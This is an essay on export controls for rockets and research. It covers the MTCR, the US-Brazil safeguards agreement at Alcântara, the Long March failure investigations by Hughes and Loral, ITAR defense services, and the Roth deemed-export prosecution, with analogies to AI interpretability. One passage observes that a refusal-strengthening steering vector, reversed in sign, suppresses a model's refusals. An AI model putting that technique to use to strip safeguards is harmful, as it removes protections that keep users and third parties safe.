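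India, once a target of the MTCR's controls, promised in 2008 to follow the regime's guidelines and applied to join in June 2015. Italy blocked the application that October, but the members admitted India in June 2016. American policy had required new members outside the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to give up missiles above the Category I thresholds, although the United States had made exceptions for Ukraine and South Korea. India kept its missile program, which shared an ancestor with its space launcher, and began helping to apply the controls.

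### Launching under supervision

Governments can also permit a civil launch abroad without giving the host country access to the technology. The United States does this through technology safeguards agreements, which set the terms for launching American rockets and satellites from foreign spaceports. The United States and Brazil signed one for the Alcântara Space Center in March 2019, and it took effect that December, according to the International Bar Association's *Aerospace exploration in Brazil*.

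The *Acordo entre o Governo da República Federativa do Brasil e o Governo* (Senado Federal, 2019) creates two kinds of zone. Brazil must limit entry to the "restricted areas" to people authorized by the US government. People authorized by Brazil, the United States or another participating government may enter the "controlled areas", but American staff must accompany the American equipment there. The UK government describes a similar arrangement in its own agreement with the United States, with a small "segregated area" inside a larger controlled one. The segregated area exists only while American technology is at the site for a launch.

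American officials may inspect the equipment at Alcântara at any time, without notice, and may watch the areas by camera. Only American participants may fuel or test an American rocket. Equipment can arrive in sealed containers, which American participants open in front of Brazilian officials if Brazil asks. The officials receive a written statement of the contents but may not examine, record or copy them.

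The rules on knowledge are just as strict. Unless the US government authorizes it, American participants may not help Brazilians with the design, development, production, operation, maintenance, improvement or repair of the rockets and satellites. After a failed launch, Brazil must return any American debris it finds without studying or photographing it, unless both sides agree otherwise, for instance to protect public health. Both governments agree to let their companies share the information needed to find the cause of a failure, but only as far as national security and foreign policy allow. Failure investigations are among the hardest cases for this kind of agreement, because finding out why a rocket failed can teach people how to build a better one. The issue had already arisen in the 1990s with American satellites launched in China.

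The agreement also bars Brazil from spending launch income on the purchase, development, production or testing of Category I systems, though the income may support the Brazilian space program. Since large launchers are Category I, Brazil apparently can't use the income to develop one, even for purely civil launches. The agreement thus treats much less space activity as harmless than the guidelines' clause might suggest.

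Some Brazilians saw such terms as an affront to sovereignty. The International Bar Association recounts that Brazil's Congress rejected an earlier agreement, partly because it appeared to give the United States control over the base and to keep Brazilians out. The Wilson Center considers the 2019 version more reciprocal and says it gives Brazil a veto over American participants. But the text only requires the two governments to consult if Brazil objects to someone, and does not guarantee that Brazil will get its way.

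The Brazilian arrangement gives the foreign partner less than India's revised engine deal did, because India took possession of the engines, while Brazil only hosts the launch of a rocket it never possesses. This supervision works partly because a rocket is large, stays under guard and is normally gone after one flight. Such supervision also takes time to negotiate. Canada and the United States announced in August 2024 that they had concluded substantive talks on an agreement, but two years later SpaceQ found no public record that they had signed it.

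### The American policy change of January 2025

For decades, the United States made little use of the space-program clause. Under the policy in force from September 1993, which Van Diepen describes in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*, it generally did not encourage launcher programs in MTCR countries unless it had supported them before 1987. In practice, the exceptions were the programs of Japan and the European Space Agency. The United States did not support launcher programs in non-member countries.

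President Biden changed this in a memorandum signed on January 3, 2025. The administration never released the full text, but Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the guidance took effect immediately. Officials would consider Category I launcher exports case by case for "select and vetted partner space programs", whether governmental or commercial, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025). Partners outside the regime could qualify, but the United States would still generally refuse to support Category I military missiles in non-member countries.

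One limit in the new policy may be narrower than the MTCR's ban on exporting Category I production facilities. The White House summary rules out "complete production facilities" with everything needed to produce a Category I system independently. Van Diepen takes this as a reaffirmation of the old ban, and the White House does promise in the summary to follow the guidelines. But the wording could also allow the supply of part of a plant, and only the unpublished memorandum could show which reading is correct.

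Van Diepen warns that the change will hurt American makers of missiles, drones and launchers by helping their foreign competitors. He also expects that it will be harder to stop other countries from using the same national discretion to supply their friends, especially when the exports are labelled civil. Another objection is that the policy treats launchers and missiles differently. Western governments had opposed launchers in Iran and North Korea on the grounds that a launcher is in effect a missile, and that position is harder to defend if Washington helps a non-member's launcher program but refuses to help its missile program. Wilson and Swope, by contrast, argue that the old policy went well beyond the guidelines. It treated allies with no weapons programs as though they were trying to build delivery systems, and other countries never adopted it.

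Both sides have a point about proliferation, but they are concerned with different risks. Wilson and Swope are persuasive about countries such as South Korea and Japan, where refusing an export prevents little. Van Diepen is concerned with what the United States can credibly ask of countries it doesn't trust. A policy based on trust in the recipient would address Wilson and Swope's concern but somewhat weaken the US position with those countries, since Russia or China can draw up its own list of trusted partners.

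Licensing officers had the new policy before it was written into the regulations. *US Has Removed ‘Big Barrier’ to Space Launch Vehicle Exports, Official Says* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reports that in March 2025 a Commerce Department official told exporters that many previously refused launcher applications could now succeed and that they should consider resubmitting them. Approval would not be automatic, because officials would still ask whether a military program might obtain the technology.

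A separate revision of the space rules began before the memorandum and has moved slowly. In October 2024, the Commerce Department reduced license requirements for less sensitive space items going to more than 40 countries, and proposed to take over control of some items from the State Department. In June 2026, it sent a further rule to the White House for review (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends Space-Related Export Controls IFR to OMB*, 2026).

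On August 20, 2026, President Trump ordered the State and Commerce Departments to update export controls within 120 days (by December 18) to help American companies sell space transportation to allies and partners. The order, in the White House's *The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026), does not name the allies. Sean Wilson, a former White House space official who co-wrote the 2025 analysis with Swope, sees the order as a continuation of Biden's shift. But in CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch*, he complains that the detailed regulations still largely do not reflect that shift.

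### Separating civil use from dangerous use

Wilson and Swope would like the MTCR to distinguish launchers for trusted allies from missiles, and liquid-fuel launchers from solid-fuel ones. The Indian case partly supports the second distinction, since the solid-fuel stage became part of a missile and the hydrogen engine did not. But "liquid-fuel" is too broad a category, because Agni's second stage burned liquid propellants that can be stored at ordinary temperatures. A better criterion would be whether the propellants boil away in storage, though it would not completely separate launchers from missiles, since early intercontinental missiles such as the American Atlas used liquid oxygen.

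A criterion of this kind works when the civil item has a property that makes it inconvenient as a weapon. Without such a property, a government must trust the recipient or supervise the use, as the United States does at Alcântara. Either approach can permit a useful launch, but the rocket remains just as suitable for a warhead.

Interpretability tools may lack such a property. A steering vector that strengthens a model's refusals can suppress them when its sign is reversed, and it is equally easy to store and quick to use either way. It is unclear whether a government can separate civil use from dangerous use when the same item serves both.

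## The Long March crash investigations: when diagnosis was treated as an export

In the 1990s, American satellite companies helped China find out why its rockets kept failing. The US government treated their help as an export that needed a license, even though they shipped no rocket parts. This episode is the closest parallel to interpretability in rocketry, because the engineers used measurements from inside a failed system to explain what it had done.

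The companies had a commercial reason to help. From 1990, China launched foreign satellites on its Long March rockets at low prices, and American companies had built many of those satellites. Their help raised security concerns because the rockets were related to missiles. According to Kan's *China* (2003), a chronology from the Congressional Research Service, the CSS-4 intercontinental missile also served as the booster for the Long March 2, 3 and 4. The same state organizations developed both missiles and launchers.

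### The fairing failures of 1992 and 1995

On December 21, 1992, a Long March 2E exploded about 48 seconds after liftoff, destroying Optus B2, a satellite Hughes had built for an Australian operator. Hughes assigned 27 people to investigate. Its chief technologist, Al Wittmann, came to doubt what Chinese engineers had told him about the strength of the fairing, the shell that protects the satellite during the climb. He concluded that the fairing had collapsed and crushed the satellite.

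The State Department's license barred Hughes from giving any technical assistance that might help China improve its rockets. Hughes maintained that a Defense Department monitor had cleared each disclosure in advance. The monitor doubted this, and Hughes's records only partly supported its claim. The House Select Committee that investigated the affair, usually known as the Cox Committee, pointed out that the monitor had no power to widen the license anyway.

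Another Long March 2E failed on January 26, 1995, while carrying Hughes's Apstar 2 satellite. Hughes again blamed the fairing, while the Chinese investigators blamed vibration where the satellite joined the rocket. By then the Commerce Department licensed some commercial satellites, but the State Department still had to license anything that would improve a rocket. A Commerce official approved the release of Hughes's findings because he thought the fairing was part of the satellite, which he later acknowledged was a mistake.

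According to Kan, the Defense Department concluded in December 1998 that Hughes had revealed "serious flaws" in how Chinese engineers modeled the air loads on the fairing. Hughes had also shown them how to improve their coupled loads analysis, a calculation of the forces that a rocket and its satellite exert on each other in flight. *Clumsy Distortion of the Facts*, part of the Chinese government's July 1999 rebuttal of the Cox Committee, says that Chinese engineers already knew the method. A Chinese journal had described it in 1980, and a Fudan University textbook later covered it. Both accounts could be true, because engineers can learn a calculation from a textbook and still need someone to point out which of their assumptions are wrong.

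US agencies disagreed about how much the fairing advice might help China's missiles, but the Select Committee found agreement that any gain would be in reliability, not in range or accuracy. China's deployed missiles had no fairings, though a future submarine-launched missile might use one.

### The Intelsat 708 crash

On February 15, 1996, the first Long March 3B tipped over before it cleared the launch tower at Xichang. It flew for 22 seconds and hit a hillside, destroying a nearby village and the Intelsat 708 satellite, which the American company Space Systems/Loral had built. Chinese officials reported six deaths, while other accounts put the number at about 100.

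Investigators soon suspected the inertial platform, the part of the guidance system that gives the rocket a fixed reference for direction. Gyroscopes detect any tilt, and motors turn a set of nested frames to cancel it, so the platform keeps its orientation while the rocket turns around it. The Long March 3B's platform had an extra frame, called the follow-up frame. In such designs, the extra frame turns with the rocket's larger movements, which keeps the other frames from lining up and losing their freedom to turn. If its motor fails, the platform can tilt, and the rocket steers by a false reference.

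China Great Wall Industry Corporation, the state launch company, announced on February 27 that the platform had failed. By late March its engineers had identified four possible causes: a broken wire to the motor of the inner frame, a jammed inner frame, an open circuit in the follow-up frame, and environmental stress. By mid-April they were presenting only faults in the inner frame. The rocket had veered three times, at intervals of just over seven seconds, and they thought a broken wire had lost and regained contact each time.

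Insurers had paid almost $500 million in claims for earlier Chinese failures, and another Hughes satellite, Apstar 1A, was due to fly on a Long March 3. In March, the insurers refused to cover the satellite without a final report on the crash and an independent review of China's investigation. China Great Wall asked Wah Lim, a senior vice president at Loral, to chair the review. Lim recruited engineers from Loral, Hughes and Daimler-Benz Aerospace, along with retired specialists from Intelsat, British Aerospace and General Dynamics.

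The committee met in Palo Alto, California, in late April and in Beijing on April 30 and May 1. It found two gaps in the broken-wire theory. The Chinese simulation reproduced only the first seven or eight seconds of the flight, and the telemetry (the measurements the rocket radioed to the ground) showed a flat signal from the follow-up frame's angle sensor even though the rocket was swinging about. The Chinese engineers had dismissed this signal as bad data. The committee asked them to explain it, and suggested that a single lasting break would account for the flight more simply than a wire that kept reconnecting. The break might also be somewhere other than the inner frame.

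The committee's preliminary report ran to about 200 pages, including minutes and written questions and answers. It recommended that China account for the whole flight, first with a mathematical simulation and then with real guidance hardware in a simulated flight. It also recommended better quality control, a review of the environmental tests, and backup components where a single fault could destroy the rocket.

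Loral faxed a draft of its report to China Great Wall on May 7 and the final version on May 10. Loral had no license for the review, and no US official saw the report before Loral sent it. On May 10, Loral's export control manager, apparently unaware that China already had the draft, told the committee's secretary that no copy could go out without the State Department's approval. A Defense Department analyst, Robert Kovac, learned of the report a few days later from an article in *Space News*, and the government told both companies to stop.

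Around May 20, Chinese engineers began testing the follow-up frame. In September, China Great Wall dropped the inner-frame theory and announced that the circuit driving the follow-up frame had failed. The engineers traced the fault to deteriorated joints between gold and aluminum in an amplifier.

The Defense Department thought the committee had very likely led China to the true cause. China's government denied this in *Clumsy Distortion of the Facts*. It said Chinese engineers had settled on the follow-up frame through theoretical analysis in early April, decided on April 9 to simulate its failure, and spent the next month preparing the equipment. It also said they had shown the committee only results that tests had confirmed.

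The rebuttal is right that the follow-up frame was on China's list before the committee existed, and the test equipment, which included a rotating stand and an on-board computer, would have taken time to prepare. But the engineers in Beijing gave the committee a chart that ruled out everything except the inner frame. A policy of holding back unconfirmed results could explain why they kept quiet about the follow-up frame, but not why they told the committee they had eliminated it. The committee's questions most likely revived, or at least sped up, a line of inquiry that some Chinese engineers had already considered.

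### How advice became a defense service

The 1992 edition of ITAR counted help with the design, repair, modification or use of a military item as a defense service. Launch vehicles were on the US Munitions List, the State Department's list of such items, so helping to fix a Long March required a license, even though the rocket was Chinese and the Americans had exported no part of it. The definition applied even if the help involved nothing secret.

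Loral's technology control manager misunderstood this. At the first meeting, he told committee members that without a license they could ask questions, accept or reject China's conclusions, and discuss information in the public domain. State Department officials later explained why the advice about public information was wrong. Giving a foreigner an encyclopedia article does not normally require a license, but an experienced engineer who supplies the same article while discussing a particular rocket may be performing a defense service, because the engineer chose the article and is guiding the discussion.

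A question can guide a discussion in the same way. When the committee asked why the follow-up frame's signal was flat, it used data that China already had and disclosed no American design, but the question drew attention to the part that had failed.

*Satellites, Security, and Scandal* (Lamb 2005) quotes a later exchange on this point. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, argued that Hughes's conduct was not a defense service, either because it involved no technical data or because the Constitution protected it as speech. William Lowell, the State Department official in charge of munitions licensing, replied in 2002 that the rules governed companies' conduct in helping foreign rocket programs, not speech. He added that a company could perform a defense service using only public information.

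Lamb asks what purpose such a policy could serve if nothing secret was involved. The encyclopedia example suggests one answer, which is that an expert saves the recipient the work of finding out which of many public facts matters. Lamb's objection is stronger when the recipient could easily find another expert. Lamb thinks European engineers could have given China much the same advice, and the committee's work supports this, since its British member, John Holt, drafted the technical part of the report.

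The State Department later named failure analysis explicitly in the regulations. Its *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2014) classifies helping a foreign person analyze a launch failure as a defense service, regardless of who owns the rocket or satellite and of "whether technical data is used." Defense Department officials must monitor investigations of failed foreign launches that carried American-controlled satellites.

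The same rule removed military controls from raw readings sent to or from a satellite or spacecraft, such as temperatures, voltages and sensor output. The readings stay exempt even after someone converts them into readable units. The exemption does not mention launch vehicles, so it would not clearly cover the Long March's telemetry. Still, the rule treats measurements differently from help in explaining a failure. If officials applied the same distinction to AI, people might be able to share a list of a model's activations without a license but need one to share an expert's explanation of them.

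The general definition has changed less. eCFR's *Defense service* reproduces the version in force on June 8, 2026, which includes help with testing, an activity missing from the 1992 list. In July 2024, the State Department (2024) proposed a revision after a review of activities that give "a critical military or intelligence advantage". The National Law Review (2024) reports that the revision would have named consulting, alongside training, as a form of assistance. The June 2026 text lacks this change, but "assistance" is probably broad enough to cover a consultant who explains a crash.

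### How much harm the committee did

Loral told the State Department in June 1996 that its staff had acted in good faith and that harm to American interests "appears to have been minimal". Hughes concluded that its employees had made no unauthorized exports by taking part in the review. In 1998, Loral went further and denied advising China on how to fix any problem with the rocket. That denial is hard to reconcile with the report's recommendations on wiring, testing and quality control.

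Government agencies disagreed about the harm, partly because they asked different questions.

| Agency | Date | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Central Intelligence Agency | June 1996 | The report disclosed no significant missile know-how and raised no proliferation concern |
| Defense Department | August 1996 | Potential for moderate harm to national security |
| State Department | March 1997 | The information could significantly improve the production and reliability of the guidance system |
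| Defense Technology Security Administration, the Pentagon's export-control office | May 1997 | A serious violation, likely to make China's rockets and missiles more reliable |
| Interagency team | July 1998 | China may have found the fault sooner, and its exposure to Western diagnostic processes was the greatest technical concern |

The CIA considered only whether the report could help ballistic missiles, and found little in it that would. The interagency team also thought this guidance system was an unlikely choice for China's future intercontinental missiles. The Cox Committee's technical expert considered it light and compact enough for a mobile missile such as the DF-31, though engineers would have to make it more rugged, and China would probably prefer a better system if it had one.

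The interagency team's main worry, which did not depend on this dispute, was that Chinese engineers could apply a better way of investigating failures to any rocket or missile. Correcting the amplifier joints could help only rockets that used the same unit. The engineers had seen experienced outsiders refuse to dismiss an awkward reading, insist on an explanation for the whole flight, and propose tests that could rule each cause in or out. Chang Yang, a deputy director of the Beijing institute that designed control devices, attended both sets of meetings and could have passed on what he learned to missile engineers. It is not publicly known whether he did. The team's conclusions were still in draft when the Cox Committee finished its investigation, and the team described what exposure to these methods could do, not an improvement it had observed.

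Lamb argues that the harm was marginal because the Americans mainly helped China find its problems sooner, which made its rockets more reliable but did not increase their range or accuracy. Lamb adds that the companies believed they had learned more about Chinese launch technology than the Chinese had learned from them. Lamb also writes that none of the government investigations found actual harm to national security, but Kan cites press reports that at least three classified studies did find harm.

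A gain in reliability can also matter more than Lamb suggests. Suppose better diagnosis raises the number of missiles that work from 85 in every 100 to 95. At the old failure rate, a country would need about 112 missiles to have 95 that work, so the improvement is worth about a dozen extra missiles. The MTCR's thresholds for range and payload would not capture this gain, because no missile flies farther or carries more.

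### The settlements and China's later launches

The Justice Department investigated both companies but filed no criminal charges. In January 2002, Loral settled with the State Department for $20 million, made up of a $14 million fine and at least $6 million to improve its compliance with export rules. Lamb writes that Loral admitted the violations, but Kan quotes the company's announcement that it had settled "without admitting or denying the government's charges".

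The State Department charged Hughes and Boeing in December 2002 with 123 violations, covering the 1995 and 1996 failures and several other satellite projects. They settled in March 2003 for $32 million. Of that, $20 million went to the government and the rest was for compliance work, including a $4 million credit for work they had already done. Because neither case went to trial, no court decided whether the committee's questions and advice were defense services, or whether the Constitution protected them.

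China's launch record did improve. By October 2003, Kan reports, China had announced 28 successful space launches in a row, starting in October 1996. For comparison, the Chinese rebuttal lists 57 Long March launches between 1970 and May 1999, with six failures. If each later launch had succeeded with the same probability, independently of the others, the chance of 28 successes in a row would have been

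$$\left(\frac{51}{57}\right)^{28} \approx 0.044$$

or a little over 4%. The 57 launches include some from the successful run itself, so the earlier success rate was lower and luck is an even less likely explanation. On the other hand, counting from just after a failure makes any run look longer than a randomly chosen series of launches would.

The record is decent evidence that China's rockets became more reliable, but it can't show why. In April 1997, Chinese engineers announced 44 corrective actions, which together addressed all of the committee's recommendations. A year earlier, before the committee's work, they had listed far fewer, and only two of those matched the recommendations. But Loral denied that its participation had led to any of the improvements. The engineers had also had another year to investigate, insurers were pressing for better practices, and the launch company had its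 own reasons to be careful after a crash that destroyed a village.

China could also build reliable rockets without this kind of help. According to *Clumsy Distortion of the Facts*, the Long March 2C flew 20 times without a failure between 1975 and 1998, and 14 of those flights came before the joint analysis with Hughes in 1995. The corrected guidance unit flew on the Long March 3A, 3B and 3C, so it can't explain the successes of other models. Better diagnostic methods or better management could. To separate these causes, an analyst would need China's internal test and failure records for both missiles and launchers, from before and after the meetings.

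### Commercial satellites on the military list

The crash investigations had their largest effect on satellites, which had not caused the failures. The United States had moved about half of its commercial communications satellites from the State Department's military list to the Commerce Department's dual-use list in 1992, and the rest in 1996. In April 1998, the *New York Times* reported that the Justice Department was investigating Loral and Hughes. Members of Congress asked why President Clinton had allowed Loral, whose chairman was a leading Democratic donor, to export another satellite to China that February. The Justice Department later found no evidence that the donations had bought the decision.

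Congress put the satellites back on the military list through a defense bill that Clinton signed in October 1998, and the change took effect on March 15, 1999. Congress acted before the main investigation was finished, since the Cox Committee approved its classified report only on December 30. Lamb attributes the change to three overlapping disputes: one over whether to engage with China or contain it, one between the State and Commerce Departments over licensing, and one between congressional Republicans and a president facing impeachment. Lamb notes that critics of China had raised legitimate concerns, but thinks the politics left little room to weigh the costs. The timing supports this reading, although the law may still have addressed a real problem.

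The new rules covered far more than advice to rocket engineers. The law treated every communications satellite as a military item, and the State Department extended its controls to components and some fundamental research. The law also took away the president's power to remove satellites from the list of military items. Congress restored that power in 2013, after the Defense and State Departments reported that certain satellites were not critical to national security and did not contain uniquely American technology.

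From November 2014, most commercial communications satellites and less capable imaging satellites returned to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. The State Department replaced broad military control with a list of specific properties that kept a satellite under military control. An imaging satellite stayed on the military list if, for example, its telescope had an opening wider than 0.35 meters and recorded fewer than 40 bands of visible or infrared light. The military list also covered satellites that could track objects autonomously in real time, gather signals intelligence or attack other spacecraft. Parts specially designed for a satellite moved to the dual-use list unless the military list named them.

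The department based the new list on a satellite's capabilities rather than its owner's intended use, so it refused to exempt amateur radio satellites as a class. Companies asked for a larger telescope threshold to match what was already on the world market, and the department postponed a decision while it gathered more comments. A list of properties is easier for exporters to apply than a blanket control, but like the drone thresholds, it goes out of date as technology spreads.

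The State Department kept its control on failure analysis, which officials had judged more sensitive than the satellites themselves. An exporter could now get a Commerce Department license for an ordinary communications satellite, but its engineers still needed the State Department's permission to help a foreign launch company work out why the satellite had failed to reach orbit.

How much the 1999 change cost American companies is disputed. In figures Lamb cites from a 2002 study by Lewis, the American share of the satellite component market fell from 90% in 1995 to 56% in 1999, while Europe's rose from 10% to 34%. These figures are poor evidence against the 1999 rules, which were in force for less than ten months of that period. For most of the preceding years, the United States had been loosening its controls. Earlier sanctions on China may have made American suppliers seem unreliable,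 but Lamb also mentions unfavorable exchange rates, new competitors and European governments' support for their own space industries.

The behavior of customers and competitors after 1999 is better evidence. The European Space Agency worked with manufacturers on components they could market as "ITAR-free", meaning without American parts under the State Department's control. Companies had no reason to advertise this unless customers wanted to avoid the American rules, but this marketing doesn't show how many sales American companies lost. In 2014, the State Department expected the return to Commerce licensing to change exports by less than $100 million a year, but it made that estimate to satisfy a regulatory requirement, not to measure past losses.

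### Does diagnostic help improve dangerous systems?

The Long March investigations suggest that diagnostic help can make another country's rockets more reliable, though the evidence is much weaker for missiles than for launchers. The committee probably helped China correct the Long March 3B's guidance system sooner, which may have prevented another crash. There is no public evidence that a Chinese missile became more reliable as a result, but countries keep missile failures secret, so an improvement could have gone unnoticed.

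The interagency team worried most about help that could improve China's general skill in finding faults. The effect of this kind of help is also the hardest to measure, and China's engineers already had decades of experience with their own failures.

Refusing to help also has drawbacks. Loral's president said he let Lim chair the committee because of serious safety problems at the launch site, and the committee's report urged China to address them. Anyone living near Xichang stood to benefit from a correct diagnosis. The U.S. government could have licensed the review and sent monitors, as it later required. But monitors can more easily stop an engineer from handing over a drawing than stop a foreign colleague from learning how a good investigation works.

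The same difficulty would arise if an American researcher used interpretability tools to explain why a foreign company's model gave wrong answers. Under ITAR, the explanation would be a defense service only if the model were a military item or part of one. China would have had to apply what it learned about a launcher to a missile, but the company might not need to apply the lesson to another system, because it could use the same repaired model for civil and military work. The company would also learn something about how to find the next fault, though it could learn much of that from published papers.

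## The Roth case: research knowledge shared with foreign students

J. Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, went to prison mainly for sharing research data with his own graduate students in Knoxville, whereas the Long March engineers had helped a foreign company with a foreign rocket. His case is a clear example of an intangible transfer, and it raises the question of when university research is exempt from export controls.

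### Plasma controls for a military drone

In October 2003, the US Air Force asked for proposals to develop plasma actuators for small military drones. These devices ionize the air next to a wing, and the resulting plasma speeds up or slows down the airflow. In theory, they could steer a drone with fewer moving parts. Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a small Knoxville company partly owned by Roth, won the contract in May 2004, and Roth worked on the project as a consultant. The project had a design phase followed by a testing phase, according to the federal appeals court ruling *United States v. Roth* (Sixth Circuit, 2011).

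For the second phase, Roth proposed two graduate assistants, an American named Truman Bonds and a Chinese citizen named Xin Dai. Daniel Sherman, a physicist at the company and Roth's former student, objected to Dai. He and Roth agreed that Bonds would handle the export-controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without it. This separation soon broke down. Mackie's *Export Control Laws, Technical Data and Academic Research Projects*, a slide presentation by one of the prosecutors, says the partners dropped it to advance the project. Dai began to see the weekly reports and also worked with the Force Stand, a rig for testing the actuators before they went into a wind tunnel. An Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, had access to the rig several times.

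Roth wanted Nourgostar to replace Dai, who was finishing his doctorate. When Sherman objected again, Roth sought support from the university. He told its export control officer, Robin Witherspoon, that the project was military but that its subject was already in the public domain. She concluded that the data was controlled and warned him not to take any of it on an upcoming lecture tour of China. Dai then left the project.

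Roth flew to China on May 16, 2006, with a printed weekly report, a flash drive of other project reports, and a laptop containing a proposal to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency that included controlled information from Boeing. Nobody opened the electronic files during the trip. But Roth had Dai email him a draft paper through a Chinese professor's account. According to Mackie, the draft used data and diagrams from two weekly reports and described the Force Stand's configuration and sensitivity.

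Sherman pleaded guilty to conspiracy in April 2008, according to the Department of Justice's *Physicist Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Violate the Arms Export Control Act* (2008). The department's *Retired University of Tennessee Professor Convicted of Arms Export Violations* (2008) reports that in September, after a seven-day trial, a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, 15 illegal exports and one count of wire fraud against the university. By Mackie's breakdown, 11 of the 15 export counts concerned disclosures to the two students, and the other four concerned China. The indictment named Roth and the company but neither student.

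A judge sentenced Roth to four years in prison in July 2009. Roth began serving the sentence in 2012, after his appeals failed, and left prison in February 2015. Kidwell, an Air Force historian, calls Roth's conviction the first for an export that took place inside the United States in *University professor is Arms Control Act violator*. Prosecutors had to prove that Roth had knowingly and willfully exported a controlled item without permission, but not that anyone in China used the data.

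### What Roth had to know

On appeal, Roth argued that the data and the Force Stand were not military items because the project was due to test the actuators on a commercially available aircraft first, and he had left before anyone fitted them to any aircraft. The Sixth Circuit rejected this argument in January 2011. The regulations cover information required for "design" and "development" as well as manufacture, and the project's final aim was a military drone, so the controls applied at every stage.

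The ruling on the Force Stand matters for any tool that only takes measurements. A Defense Department witness testified that the stand was a military item because its makers had designed it specifically to collect data for this project. It would never fly, and the drone it served did not yet exist. Its purpose was enough to make it subject to export controls, much as a missile test rig can fall under the MTCR's entries for specially designed equipment.

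Roth also argued that the government had to prove he knew the items were on the US Munitions List. The Sixth Circuit held that a defendant need only know that the conduct is unlawful. At least one earlier ruling, from the Eighth Circuit, had apparently required more. Davis and McVey (2014), in *Fourth Circuit Holds That Defendant Can Be Guilty of Criminal Violation*, describe a 2014 ammunition case in which the Fourth Circuit took a view similar to the Sixth's.

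This standard still protects people who make honest mistakes. The trial judge had told the jury not to convict Roth if he had only been negligent or had believed in good faith that his conduct was lawful. That defense was weak because Roth knew what the type of funding implied, he had signed a subcontract acknowledging the controls, and Witherspoon had warned him shortly before the trip.

The court reasoned that exporting military data is unlike breaking a complicated tax law, because only educated people with unusual access to weapons technology can export such data. That describes Roth well, but it would be less true of a student who shares code from a project without having seen the funding contract. Prosecutors would, however, struggle to prove that such a student knew the act was unlawful.

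### Deemed exports

Under US law, releasing controlled information to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* apply the rule to students, tourists, scholars and business visitors. US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected persons, such as refugees, do not count as foreign persons.

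Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release* (2016), part of the EAR, someone can release controlled technology without handing over a copy, either by discussing it or by letting another person inspect equipment that reveals it. A foreign student who walks past a closed machine has probably received nothing, but one who studies its settings may have. Using a password to give someone controlled information requires the same permission as sending it. How this applies to people who use an AI model online is a separate dispute.

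The EAR and ITAR differ in the information they cover and in which of a person's nationalities they count. The EAR rule covers technology and source code, which people write and read, but not object code, which machines run. It treats a release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* (2016). The ITAR rule covers technical data about military items and treats a release as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residency, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Export* (2022).

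Suppose an engineer born in Iran has become a Canadian citizen and now works in Ohio on a visa. Under the EAR, sharing controlled dual-use technology with her counts as an export to Canada, which may not need a license. Under the ITAR, sharing military technical data with her counts as an export to both Canada and Iran. The ITAR rule guards against lasting ties to a former country, but it treats someone who left as a child the same as someone who left last year. The EAR can take more account of individual circumstances. When a foreign national's status is uncertain, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* guidance allows officials to consider family, professional and financial ties.

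### The fundamental research exclusion

The fundamental research exclusion keeps these rules from covering all university science. Without it, professors would need to check the citizenship of everyone in a seminar. The exclusion goes back to NSDD-189, a 1985 directive in which President Reagan instructed the government to classify federally funded research that needed protection and otherwise leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible.

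The EAR version covers technology and software that arise from research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, provided the researchers intend to publish and have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, in the text current in August 2026, research can still qualify if a sponsor briefly delays a paper to protect a patent or checks it for the sponsor's own confidential information. It can also qualify if a contract includes a general reminder that export laws exist.

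A project loses the exclusion if the researchers give the government power to block publication, agree to keep non-citizens off the team, or decide to keep the results secret. The results qualify again once every restriction has ended and the researchers are free to publish.

The exclusion covers the results of research, but not all the information used to produce them. If a company lends a laboratory a controlled engine drawing, the drawing remains controlled even if the laboratory plans to publish all its findings.

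ITAR has a similar exclusion, limited to accredited American institutions of higher learning. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* (2022), university research does not qualify if the researchers accept restrictions on publication, or if the government funds the work and applies specific controls on access to the results or on their dissemination.

Roth's project fell outside the exclusion on the second ground because of its contract terms. The Air Force paid for the research, the contract identified several kinds of report as export-controlled, and both the contract and Roth's subcontract incorporated rules that barred foreign nationals from the work. Mackie also emphasizes that the money came from budget category "6.2", which the Defense Department uses for applied research. That is weaker evidence, because ITAR's definition of fundamental research includes applied as well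 as basic work, but it helped to show what Roth knew.

### Universities and the security case

Officials defend these rules by arguing that foreign governments seek knowledge as well as hardware. A control that applied only at the border would be easy to avoid, since a foreign laboratory could send a student to learn a technique instead of buying the drawings. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (2022) that US agencies believed foreign entities were targeting sensitive university research. The report also mentions that a senior State Department official called in 2020 for more attention to deemed exports.

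It is much harder to establish how often universities break the rules. An earlier GAO study, *Export Controls* (December 2006), drew on meetings with officials from 13 universities and referred to a "significant but unquantifiable cost" to the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Warns of Possible University Export Control Violations* (2006) noted that the auditors had found no violations. The prosecution of Roth, whose offenses were under way by then, showed that violations did occur, but one case is little evidence of how common they were.

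Later evidence suggests that confusion is a bigger problem than deliberate evasion, at least in the cases that come to light. Over about a decade, universities most often reported violations involving exports of biological and chemical materials to the Commerce Department, with at least 12 such reports, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* (2024). Most arose because researchers had not understood the rules. These are cases that universities noticed and chose to report, and a missing license is easier to notice for a physical shipment than for a conversation. SIPRI adds that proving an intangible transfer can require specialized audits and digital forensics, and that some researchers may not realize they are exporters.

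GAO's *Export Controls* (2020) found that guidance from the State and Commerce Departments missed the issues most relevant to universities. Most of the nine universities GAO visited still had strong practices in four areas of compliance, according to Arnold & Porter's *Export Control Compliance at University* (2020), a law firm's summary.

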